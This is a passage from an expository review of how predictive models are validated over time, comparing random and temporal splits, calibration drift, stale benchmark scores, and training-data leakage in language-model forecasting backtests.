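Diebold would compare models on the full sample and keep tests like his for genuine forecasts, such as those a central bank issued before the event. In 2015 he also said it was largely false that simulated forecasts on past data are the best protection against overfitting, though he thought they were useful for learning how well models would have predicted in particular periods.

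Welch and Goyal had already answered much of this by treating performance on later data as a diagnostic, like a check for correlated errors, that a model should pass in addition to being significant in-sample. Any such check loses some power if the model is correct, but researchers run checks because they don't know whether it is. In their data, the simulated forecasts showed that good results had turned bad, which could not be seen from the full-sample R-squared. A full-sample analyst could also have found this by testing whether the weights were constant, so Diebold's position holds if the analyst runs those tests as well. An F-test or BIC alone is not enough when relations change, as the earlier simulation of a gradually reversing weight showed for BIC.

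New data could settle the argument for many models together, but testing a single model could take years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model is right on 54% of days instead of 50%, a test needs about 960 trading days, or nearly four years. For a predictor that explains 5% of the yearly variation in stock returns, even the most powerful full-sample test would need about 117 years of data.

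A decisive study would have to pool many models from unrelated fields. For each one, researchers would record the in-sample criterion and the later-period score on the day they settled the recipe, then leave it unchanged. After several years, they could see which of the two scores had better predicted how the models ranked on the new data. Wiecki and colleagues came close to this design, but their later results covered a short period and came only from trading. The study would also have to include models that researchers tried and abandoned, because published models have already done well on one of the two scores, and often both, and so would show little about which score predicts better.

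## How much do random held-out tests overstate later performance?

Studies in medicine, transport, advertising and computer security have tested the same models on both randomly held-out cases and cases from a later period. Models usually score higher on the random cases. The difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, ranges from almost nothing to about 0.1.

### The same models, scored twice

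Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Aeolus*, trained seven neural networks to predict which US flights would arrive late, using 287,845 flights from the first fifteen days of June 2024. They split the flights once at random and once by date, and the split by date used roughly the last three days as the test set. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, also used both kinds of split, with three published models that classify encrypted internet traffic. These models infer what kind of service a connection carries from the patterns that encryption doesn't hide.

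Three comparisons come from hospitals. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) covers six models that predict when children in intensive care will switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts which older patients with several chronic diseases will have a bad outcome within a year, such as an unplanned hospital stay or death. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model to identify cancer patients who feel very uncertain about their illness.

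The other three papers cover more distant subjects. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests models that predict clicks on online ads, and *RainCheck* (2026) tests models that predict rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. In *Drift Happens* (2026), Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013.

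| Prediction | Data | Later test | Random score | Later score | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late flights (Xu and colleagues) | 287,845 flights, 15 days | Last fifth of the flights | AUC 0.639 (mean of 7 models) | 0.582 | 41% |
| Type of encrypted traffic (Liu and colleagues) | Five kinds of service, 11 months | Traffic from 6 May 2021 | Macro-F1 above 90% (3 models) | About 75% | – |
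| Switch to oral antibiotics (*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures*) | Children in intensive care | Last fifth of the patients | AUC 0.847 (logistic regression) | 0.780 | 19% |
| Illness uncertainty (Lu and colleagues) | 966 patients, 6 months | 290 later patients | AUC 0.724 (202 patients) | 0.663 | 27% |
| Bad outcome within a year (Zhou and colleagues) | 690 patients, 2 years | 172 patients from the last 6 months | AUC 0.826 (207 patients) | 0.819 | 2% |
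| Ad clicks (*How Much Fresh Data*) | Ad views over successive days | Nearest later day | AUC 0.746 (logistic regression) | 0.732 | 5% |
| Rain, from station and date only (*RainCheck*) | Weather stations in Bangladesh | Later years | AUC 0.867 | 0.849 | 5% |
| Sex of the person in a portrait (Holzinger and Colletti) | 37,921 portraits, 1905–2013 | All years after the training data | Accuracy 92.8% (image network) | 79.0% | 32% |

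Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the fall from 0.639 to 0.582 removes two-fifths of the flight models' apparent advantage over guessing. The yearbook figure averages over all later years, some of them decades after the training data, so it is a poor guide to a model's performance in its first year of use.

Liu and colleagues also tested the traffic models with only their final layers adjusted to the task. These versions had macro-F1 scores of 20% to 50% on the later traffic. They were not scored on a random split, so the results don't show how much of the poor performance comes from the passage of time.

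In lending, Rahman and Tabassum scored their loan models only on later years, which gives no gap to report.

The fall in performance from the random test to the later one differs between models trained on the same data, so relying on a random test can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Among the flight models, the fall ranged from 0.023 to 0.094. One recurrent network dropped from second in the random test to sixth in the later test, although another model ranked first in both. Among the antibiotics models, boosted trees rose from fifth to second. The weakest antibiotics model improved from 0.547 to 0.583 in the later test, but its scores varied between training runs by more than that improvement.

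The gap also depends on the dates. With one cut-off date, the random test overstated the ad models' AUC on the nearest later day by about 0.014. With another, logistic regression scored 0.7457 on the nearest day, almost the same as its 0.7455 on the random test, but the random test overstated AUC by 0.009 to 0.019 two and three days further on. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares models that predict how far posts or papers will spread. The random test overstated every model's performance on a set of physics citations, often by a large margin. On the other three datasets, the same model ranked first under either kind of split, though second and third place changed.

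The two clinical studies are too small to show that their apparently opposite results really differ. Their published confidence intervals imply that the difference between the two AUCs has a standard error of roughly 0.035 in the study by Zhou and colleagues and 0.056 in the study by Lu and colleagues. The first study's result is consistent with a true fall of 0.06, and the second's with no fall. Zhou and colleagues also drew both splits from the same 690 patients, so data from some of the later patients were probably used to choose the model's seven inputs.

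### What a gap is made of

Several things can separate the two scores, and they call for different remedies.

| Source of the gap | Effect on ranking | Effect on probabilities | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring records leak into training | Looks better than it is in the random test | Look better than they are in the random test | Keep neighbours together or test on a later period |
| The mix of cases changes | AUC can rise or fall | Stay correct if the model has the relation right | Often none needed |
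| The relation changes | AUC usually falls | Usually go wrong | Refit on recent cases |
| The event rate changes | AUC hardly moves | All too high or all too low | Adjust to the new rate |

*RainCheck* shows how a random split can leak information about the day being predicted. The training data in its random split include about 80% of the other stations' records for that day, so a flexible model given only the station and the date can learn that the day was wet. A random forest with only those inputs had an AUC of 0.889 in the random test. That was higher than any model's AUC in the later test, including those that used the previous week's rainfall, the best of which scored 0.879. For the amount of rain, the random forest's R-squared was 0.19 in the random test, 0.08 in the later test and −0.01 at stations missing from the training data.

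Leaks probably explain much of the flight result too. A storm delays many flights on the same afternoon, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Slow drift is a less likely explanation because it had only fifteen days to develop, although the last three days may have been unusual.

Repeating a random split doesn't remove leakage between training and test data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* repeated a random split ten times on readings taken every second aboard a Canadian ship, and each model's training and test scores stayed close together. With a chronological split, the scores diverged sharply for the tree-based models, because the test readings no longer had near neighbours in the training data.

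A change in the mix of cases can lower AUC even if every predicted risk is still correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 30% risk, the other half have a 10% risk, and a model assigns each patient the correct risk. Its AUC is 0.66. If only a tenth of next year's patients are high-risk, the AUC drops to 0.59, with the risks still predicted correctly. Liu and colleagues found that training and test inputs differed more under the date split than under the random split for all five kinds of service. This confirms that the cases changed, but it doesn't show how much of the 15-point fall the change caused.

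A change in the relation between predictors and outcome is harder to demonstrate. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) examined predictions of the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease for about 1.1 million patients in England. The researchers trained seven models on patients whose prediction dates fell in or before 2000, then tested them on patients from each year to 2010. Every model's AUC fell as the time between training and test patients grew, with the largest drops for heart failure and stroke.

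The rates of stroke and coronary disease had changed little, and so had most inputs apart from blood pressure and smoking. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. This suggestion rests on ruling out other explanations, but they compared the inputs one at a time, which can miss changes in how inputs combine. Their yearly refits support the suggestion, because AUC then varied by less than 2%, as expected if refitting lets a model learn a new relation.

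A change in the event rate has a simple effect if the patients who have the event still resemble earlier ones who had it, and likewise for those who don't. When the rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, each patient's odds change by the same factor:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the outcome rate halves from 20% to 10%, each patient's odds are multiplied by 4/9. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% now has a true risk of about 31%, and one with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 10%. The AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order.

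### Ranking and calibration fail separately

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the probability itself, such as by treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15%, but an agency that visits the 50 highest-scoring homes needs the model only to rank homes correctly.

Lu and colleagues found worse calibration in their later patients. They grouped patients by predicted risk and tested whether the predicted and observed numbers of cases agreed. Agreement was acceptable for the randomly held-out patients (p = 0.078) but not for the later ones (p < 0.001), and the model underestimated risk for later patients in the low-to-moderate group. Unlike the fall in AUC, this disagreement is too large to attribute to chance. However, the later group was larger, which made the test more sensitive,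 and the average squared error of the probabilities rose only from 0.168 to 0.177.

The model built by Zhou and colleagues stayed calibrated. Its calibration slope was 0.98 in the random test and 0.94 in the later one. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The event rate was 20.9% among the later patients and 21.2% overall, so the most common cause of miscalibration, a change in event rate, was largely absent.

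Refitting does not always help. The rate of heart failure changed substantially over the years, and Li and colleagues found that yearly refitting preserved the model's ranking of patients but hardly improved its calibration. They conclude that updating a model can correct for a changed relation between predictors and outcome but not for a changed event rate. The delay in observing outcomes probably contributes, because with a five-year outcome window even a newly refitted model reflects the event rate among patients scored at least five years earlier.

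With the loan models, by contrast, an update corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking. Rahman and Tabassum trained a model on loans from before 2010 and used it until 2018. Its AUC averaged 0.608, and its predicted default rates had an average error of 3.5 percentage points. They also tried adjusting the probabilities each year to match the previous year's defaults, without refitting the model. This cut the average error to 2.6 points but left the AUC at 0.608. Refitting every year on the latest three years raised the AUC to 0.661 and cut the error to 2.5 points.

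Adjusting the model every year made its scores vary more from year to year than they would have without adjustment, apparently because each adjustment also fit the noise in a single year's defaults.

The ad models' calibration error was lower on the random test than on later days in 22 of 24 comparisons. The size of this gap was steady across training runs only for logistic regression. For one of the neural networks, the error was larger on the random test in one run.

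### Performance over successive years

A single pair of scores can't show whether performance drops suddenly or fades. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, built a software package, EMDOT, to distinguish the two. For each past period, EMDOT trains a model on the data up to then and scores it on that period and every later one. The team applied it to cancer survival and to deaths from Covid-19, in intensive care and among liver transplant candidates.

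They also trained models in the usual way, on patients drawn at random from all the years. These mostly scored higher than any model that someone could have deployed at the time. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), a fuller version of the work, explains that the team split the random test set by year for this comparison. Both kinds of model were therefore tested on patients from the same year, so the difference can't be explained by some years being harder to predict. The randomly split models had the advantage of training on patients from that year and later ones.

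The AUC for lung cancer rose suddenly in 1983, when the US cancer registries began using a new code for how far a tumour had spread. Models trained at that point later lost much of their accuracy. By 1988 a more detailed code had replaced the first, and the AUC jumped again and stayed higher until the registries dropped that code in 2003. The AUC of models trained on a sliding four-year window fell sharply once the window no longer included data from before 1988. After 1988, models trained on the full history avoided this drop, perhaps because they could still rely on older inputs.

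In EMDOT's random test, boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.004 to 0.013 on colon cancer and on the national Covid-19 data. They fell behind it in less than four years on colon cancer and less than seven months on Covid-19. A hospital that rarely refits its model would therefore have chosen the wrong one by relying on the random test.

The cancer results are still too favourable because EMDOT's training data run up to each simulated date and so include five-year outcomes that nobody could have observed by then.

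Holzinger and Colletti also scored models at many successive dates. They concluded that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust afterwards. On the yearbook portraits, the image networks lost about 14 points of accuracy, while the smallest simple network lost 7. But the image networks averaged 79% on later years, compared with 62% for the simple one. The simple network also lost a slightly larger share of its lead over guessing, 37% compared with 32%. The ranking reversed only for the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing.

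Part of that decline comes from how the scores are averaged. A model trained up to 1940 can be tested on many more later years than one trained up to 2000, so early models, which had the fewest portraits to learn from, dominate the later scores. On a second task, sorting arXiv papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC from a starting 97% to 98%. All of them relied on a language model whose training had already covered the vocabulary.

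### How far to trust the comparisons

Published gaps are probably not typical. Liu and colleagues propose a method meant to withstand drift, and Xu and colleagues offer a dataset with date-based splits, so a large gap strengthens both papers. Teams that want hospitals to adopt their model have an incentive to report a small gap. A team that found no gap in ordinary data would have little reason to write about it.

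*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) avoids some of this selection by running the same comparison on every dataset with a genuine date column in a large benchmark collection. It also corrects for a problem that most other studies ignore: the early fits in a rolling test have less training data than the fits in cross-validation, which by itself lowers their scores. The paper adds a control with equally small training sets but shuffled rows, and counts only the difference between this control and the rolling test as the effect of time. For currency data, the control and the rolling test agreed. For columns that only looked like dates, the difference was 0.002. The paper concludes that random cross-validation is adequate for typical benchmark datasets without a time structure.

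That conclusion doesn't apply to hospital or lender records, where cases arrive in order and conditions change. With data like these, the gap may be small, as for the graduation models in the pooled school districts, or large, as for the smart-grid attack detector.

Most of the comparisons also test on only one later period. A single stormy day could account for much of the flight result, and the ad results show how much the choice of cut-off date can matter.

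Random held-out tests and temporal tests can share a fault, and comparing their results won't reveal it. Li and colleagues excluded patients whose records ended within five years without showing the disease, because their outcome was unknown. For heart failure, this removed about two-thirds of the three million eligible patients, but a doctor using the model would have had to score the excluded patients too.

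### The missing third score

These studies compare a random test with a later-period test and treat the later score as the truth, but neither score measures performance in deployment. To find out which is closer, researchers need a third score from the period of actual use. The pooled study proposed earlier for in-sample criteria would supply it with a few additions. For each model, researchers would also record estimates from cross-validation and several rolling cohorts, then refit the model on all the labelled data. During the period of use, they would hide the model's predictions from staff so that the predictions couldn't influence outcomes, and they would measure calibration as well as ranking.

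The precision of the average overstatement depends more on the number of models than on the size of each model's test set. Suppose that each measured AUC has a chance error of about 0.03, and that the true overstatement varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.04. With eight models, the average overstatement would have a standard error of about 0.018, too large to distinguish 0.05 from 0.03. With 50 models, the standard error would be about 0.007, small enough to distinguish them.

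An easier version treats the last few years of past data as the period of use, as Schnaubelt and Cerqueira et al. did for time series. The hospital and loan records above could be used the same way. But this can't reproduce the way records arrive late or get corrected, and its designers already know what happened in those years.

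## Testing language models on dated questions

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Developers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark's questions may come from many years, but the published result is usually one score averaged over all of them. Someone who wants to know how well a model will classify next month's patents may be relying on an average that includes patents from as far back as 2006.

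The model answers the questions from all those years with the same weights, which its developer trained on text collected up to a date called the training cutoff. For each score, the date of the questions affects how closely they resemble next month's, and the cutoff determines whether the answers could have been in the training text.

### One model for each year of web text

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how much web text changes over time. They used three large collections of web pages that developers train language models on, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. For each year of each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million weights on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then measured its loss on text from every year.

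Some years' text is harder to predict than others. To allow for this, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

Excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years moved apart. It was also larger when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse. A likely reason is that text contains information about earlier events but not later ones. A random split of text from all years tests a model in both directions, but a deployed model is always used on text newer than its training data, which is the harder direction.

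Part of the change happened because Common Crawl, the archive all three collections draw on, widened its coverage in 2017. The number of distinct websites then doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. AI-written text may have sped up the change after 2022, but most of the trends began earlier.

### How old scores go stale

To test whether scores also become outdated, Thomas and colleagues ran 13 open models on 12 datasets with dated examples. Six of the models can also reason at length before answering, which brings the total to 19 if those versions are counted separately. The tasks included classifying patents, matching court opinions to the cases they cite and rating software vulnerabilities. The datasets covered various periods between 1999 and 2025.

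The first test used the score from one to eight years earlier as the forecast for each year, and the errors grew steadily as the gap lengthened. Errors in forecasts of monthly scores also grew with the gap, and the largest errors grew most. The 90th-percentile error was about 2.5 points higher with a gap of 48 months than with a gap of one month.

Scores can rise or fall as questions get newer. Two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on newer questions about the news and worse on newer scientific citations. An average over all years would underestimate their performance on recent news questions and overestimate it on recent citations.

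The team then compared ways of forecasting the next score from all the earlier ones. The historical average ignores the dates, while persistence repeats the latest score. Exponential smoothing falls between the two, taking a weighted average in which each score has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one after it. If the fraction is one half, the latest score gets about half of the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model for forecasting time series. The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point scale.

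| Forecast | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using the latest score instead of the historical average cut the error by about a third in the yearly data and a fifth in the monthly data. The yearly gain is only about one point, which matters mainly when the candidates are close. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from 2023 to 2025, using the latest score cut the error by 45.1%. Smoothing beat the latest score on the 10 monthly datasets, probably because a single month's score is noisy.

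The straight line helped little in the yearly data, where the scores evidently changed less steadily than the falling weight in the earlier example.

The LiveCodeBench figure comes from 28 models but only 12 target months. A month of hard problems lowers every model's score, so the forecasts are far from independent. With any one month left out, the gain was between 41.5% and 49.3%. Leaks might also have contributed, since solutions to the older problems could have been in the training text and raised the old scores. When Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's cutoff, for both the forecasts and the history behind them, the gain was still 39.0%.

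The evidence from the 12 datasets is less direct. Four of them end by 2022, before any of the models existed, and most of the years in the others also fall before the models' cutoffs. Forecasting how a recent model would score on patents from 2015 shows that neighbouring years resemble each other, but not how quickly scores change after the cutoff, when people use the model.

### Better forecasts, worse choices

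Most people read benchmark scores to choose a model. Thomas and colleagues therefore drew every possible shortlist from the 19 models, picked the model with the highest forecast from each, and checked whether it did best in the next period. With yearly scores, choosing by either the latest score or Chronos-2's forecast found the best model more often than choosing by the historical average. Both methods also roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than two points of accuracy short of the best model.

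Choosing models by their historical average failed worst on a task of assigning scientific papers to subjects. This method selected Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although a version of Qwen3-32B was the best in 10 of them. Llama had led in the early years, and those years still dominated the average.

With monthly scores, the latest score gave smaller forecast errors than the historical average but chose the best model less often. To explain this, Thomas and colleagues split each model's forecast error into the average error of all 19 models and the remainder. The average part is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. When they removed it, the latest score's advantage over the historical average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2's fell only from 38.2% to 23.3%.

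For example, suppose model A is two points better than model B, and the questions have recently become six points harder for both.

| | Model A | Model B | Average error | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the past year | 72 | 70 | 6 | A |
| Latest month | 65 | 66 | 1.5 | B |
| Next month's actual score | 66 | 64 | | |

The latest scores are much closer to next month's because they reflect the harder questions. But they also include a month of chance variation, which is enough to rank the worse model first.

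In rolling temporal validation, the analyst can forecast a model's deployed performance from its separate cohort scores, since averaging them hides any trend. To choose between candidate models, the analyst should smooth the scores across cohorts by the amount that best predicts the gaps between the models. Choosing the amount that best predicts the raw scores can give the latest cohort too much weight, as it did in the monthly data.

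Model rankings don't always change when the test documents are updated. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested search models on technical documents from October 2024 and again on documents from October 2025. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of up to 0.978, although the test covered only one topic and one year.

### When the answer is in the training text

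Researchers also test whether language models can forecast events. Because waiting for the events can take months or years, they often run a backtest, asking the model to predict something that has already happened as if it were still in the future. With an ordinary model, the analyst prevents leaks by choosing which records to train on, but someone testing a commercial language model cannot choose its training text, which may include the outcome.

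In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. The main test used 675 trials with known results. A second test used 136 trials whose official status became final after 1 December 2025, the cutoff of GPT-5.5. Fezzi also gave each model a description of every trial in the main test, without the title, and asked for the trial's eight-digit registry number.

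| Model | Gave the exact registry number | AUC, known trials | AUC, later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Nobody could guess such a number from a description, so the models must have memorised many of the trials. These scores leave out the number of patients enrolled because the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, which is usually low when a trial stops early.

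Splitting the trials by the date their results were posted, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem. Claude gave the exact number for 66% of the trials with results posted in 2025 or later, because those trials had ended before its cutoff. A split by date works only if it uses the date the outcome became knowable.

The fall in the last column may not be due to memory alone. Claude's cutoff was June 2026, so it could have seen 93 of the 136 later outcomes, yet its score fell almost as far as GPT-5.5's. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on those 93 trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen, whereas memory would have produced a larger lead on the 93. Only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, so the 0.24 is very uncertain. The later trials were probably also harder to predict.

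A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the answer was already known in 2025, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

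### Instructions and stated cutoffs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what happened after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on about 470 forecasting questions, using the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their cutoffs than on those settled afterwards. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

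Asking the model to show its reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The models trained to reason at length referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a stricter prompt that requires the model to list each fact it uses and the date it became public. A memorised outcome can still affect the forecast without appearing in that list.

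*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards with multiple-choice questions about dated US economic facts. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts, compared with about 27% for guessing, but chose an option saying it knew the value for only 38%. When it chose an option saying it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. Telling it to assume an earlier date cut the share of answers claiming prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. Dropping every question the model claimed to know would therefore leave many leaked answers in the test.

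Published cutoffs are also unreliable. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021. Paleka and colleagues found a possible error in the other direction. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month. It could have guessed the date, because the press had discussed the meeting beforehand. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

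### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Many researchers look for leaks by checking whether a model's score falls on questions settled after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that such a fall doesn't prove there was a leak. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training text. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Training text covers more of the background to events close to the cutoff, so a model's score can fall on later questions even without a leak. Some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured could have the same cause.

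Two medical benchmarks show why comparing scores on older and newer questions may not reveal whether test questions leaked into training data. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their cutoffs, which could reflect leaks, outdated knowledge or both. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop on recent exams, but easier recent questions could have hidden the effect of a leak.

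Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose that a model would honestly forecast a probability $p$, and that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $y$. The remaining error is $(1-w)(p-y)$, so the squared loss becomes

$$(1-w)^2(p-y)^2$$

If a model without leaked information forecasts 40% and the event happens, its squared-error loss is 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the loss falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. By the same formula, leaks reduce the loss most on questions where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong.

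Zhang and Stadie propose detecting memorised outcomes by looking for a sudden jump in a model's score at the cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop at that date. To check the method, they further trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. That copy's score jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 compared with older models from the same company. A comparison with other companies' models showed no significant jump. For the leading models in that comparison, the method could reliably detect only jumps larger than about 0.05 to 0.11, so finding no jump doesn't prove that a backtest is free of memorised outcomes.

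### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models this way, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on the answers. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when the training text ended before the year of the headline and 3.65 when they used the 2024 model for every year, so training on later text inflated the ratio by about 14%.

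These models have only 1.3 billion weights, so a backtest of one is weak evidence of how well a much larger model forecasts. They are more useful as a baseline for measuring how much a modern model remembers. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2%. A model trained on text up to 2011 had an AUC of 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it couldn't have known the answers, because its general associations with dates happened to match the outcomes. Comparing a modern model with chance, an AUC of 0.50, would therefore overstate its memory.

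Six of the seven modern models still beat a set of date-limited models on the same questions. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models in actual growth forecasts, they couldn't detect any benefit from memory. The test had only 50 quarters of data, so it could reliably detect an effect of memory only if it changed the typical error by roughly 9% to 13%, and the estimated effects were a few percent.

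Keeping later facts out of the training text is also hard. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the presidency in 1936.

### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, so a backtest has to limit them to pages from before the question's date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the date filters of two search engines on about 390 forecasting questions. With Google, at least one page contained major information from after the question's date for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had changed since their stated date, and others were old articles with links to current news beside them.

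El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model the pages for 93 questions that each had at least one answer-revealing page. With the pages containing major leaks, its Brier score was 0.108. With only the clean pages, it was 0.242, about the same as the 0.244 it got without searching and close to the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Leaks would have a smaller effect over all questions, because many have no answer-revealing page.

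*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds more safeguards. A second model checks each result for information from after the forecast date, the data tools stop at that date, and the system blocks websites that publish the outcomes. Even good filters miss some leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 results that had passed the filter contained a later fact. If a system read 100 such results per question and leaks occurred independently, about 75% of questions would have at least one leak. With ten results per question, about 13% would. Many of these facts would be irrelevant to the question, but a few would reveal the answer.

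Filtering pages by date also can't undo the way a search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about US politics, a connection that became strong only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Saved copies of old pages don't contain later edits, but today's search engine may still determine which copies appear. A simple keyword search avoids that, though the pages it finds are usually less useful.

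### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

As with other models, the surest safeguard is to store the forecasts before the events occur. A live test still has to cover more than one period, because many outcomes can depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the result of an election that either side is equally likely to win. A model that answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that answers as if one side were certain to win has an equal chance of getting a perfect score of 0 or the worst possible score of 1. If ten models each pick a side at random and answer this way, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and rank above the model that answers 50%.

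Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several separate periods, and moving the forecast date as well as the dates of the outcomes, so that the election is uncertain in only one period. This is rolling temporal validation with live cohorts, and its main drawback is that it is slow. Four six-month periods take two years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

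## What changes when decisions affect the outcomes

Storing forecasts and waiting for the outcomes is a fair test only if nobody acts on the forecasts in the meantime. When a city inspects a restaurant or a hospital treats a patient because of a model's score, the decision affects what goes into the records. Some researchers therefore hold that no test on past records is enough for a model that guides decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that introducing a predictive model amounts to a change of policy, and that analysts should judge it by its effect on decisions and outcomes.

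The algebra behind this view is short. Suppose staff treat a share $\pi(x)$ of the cases with inputs $x$, and the risk of the event is $r_1(x)$ with treatment and $r_0(x)$ without it. As van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, the event rate in the records is then

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,r_0(x)+\pi(x)\,r_1(x)$$

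A model fitted to past records estimates this rate under the old $\pi$. Once staff use the model, $\pi$ changes, and so does the relation between inputs and outcomes, even if both risks stay the same. Ordinary drift may show up in earlier cohorts, but this change cannot, because it starts at deployment.

### When outcomes exist only for the cases someone checked

Facilities that nobody inspects have no recorded outcome, and they can make up most of the top of a model's list. DSSG's *Resource prioritization systems*, another part of the Triage tutorial, scores 18,719 Chicago food facilities as of 1 December 2015. In the next six months, inspectors visited 5,712 of them and failed 1,509 (26%). The top 15% of one logistic regression's list contained 2,808 facilities, of which inspectors visited 1,007. The model's precision among those 1,007 was 34%, and Triage leaves the other 1,801 out of the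 calculation. Precision across all 2,808 could be anywhere from 12%, if every uninspected facility would have passed, to 76%, if every one would have failed.

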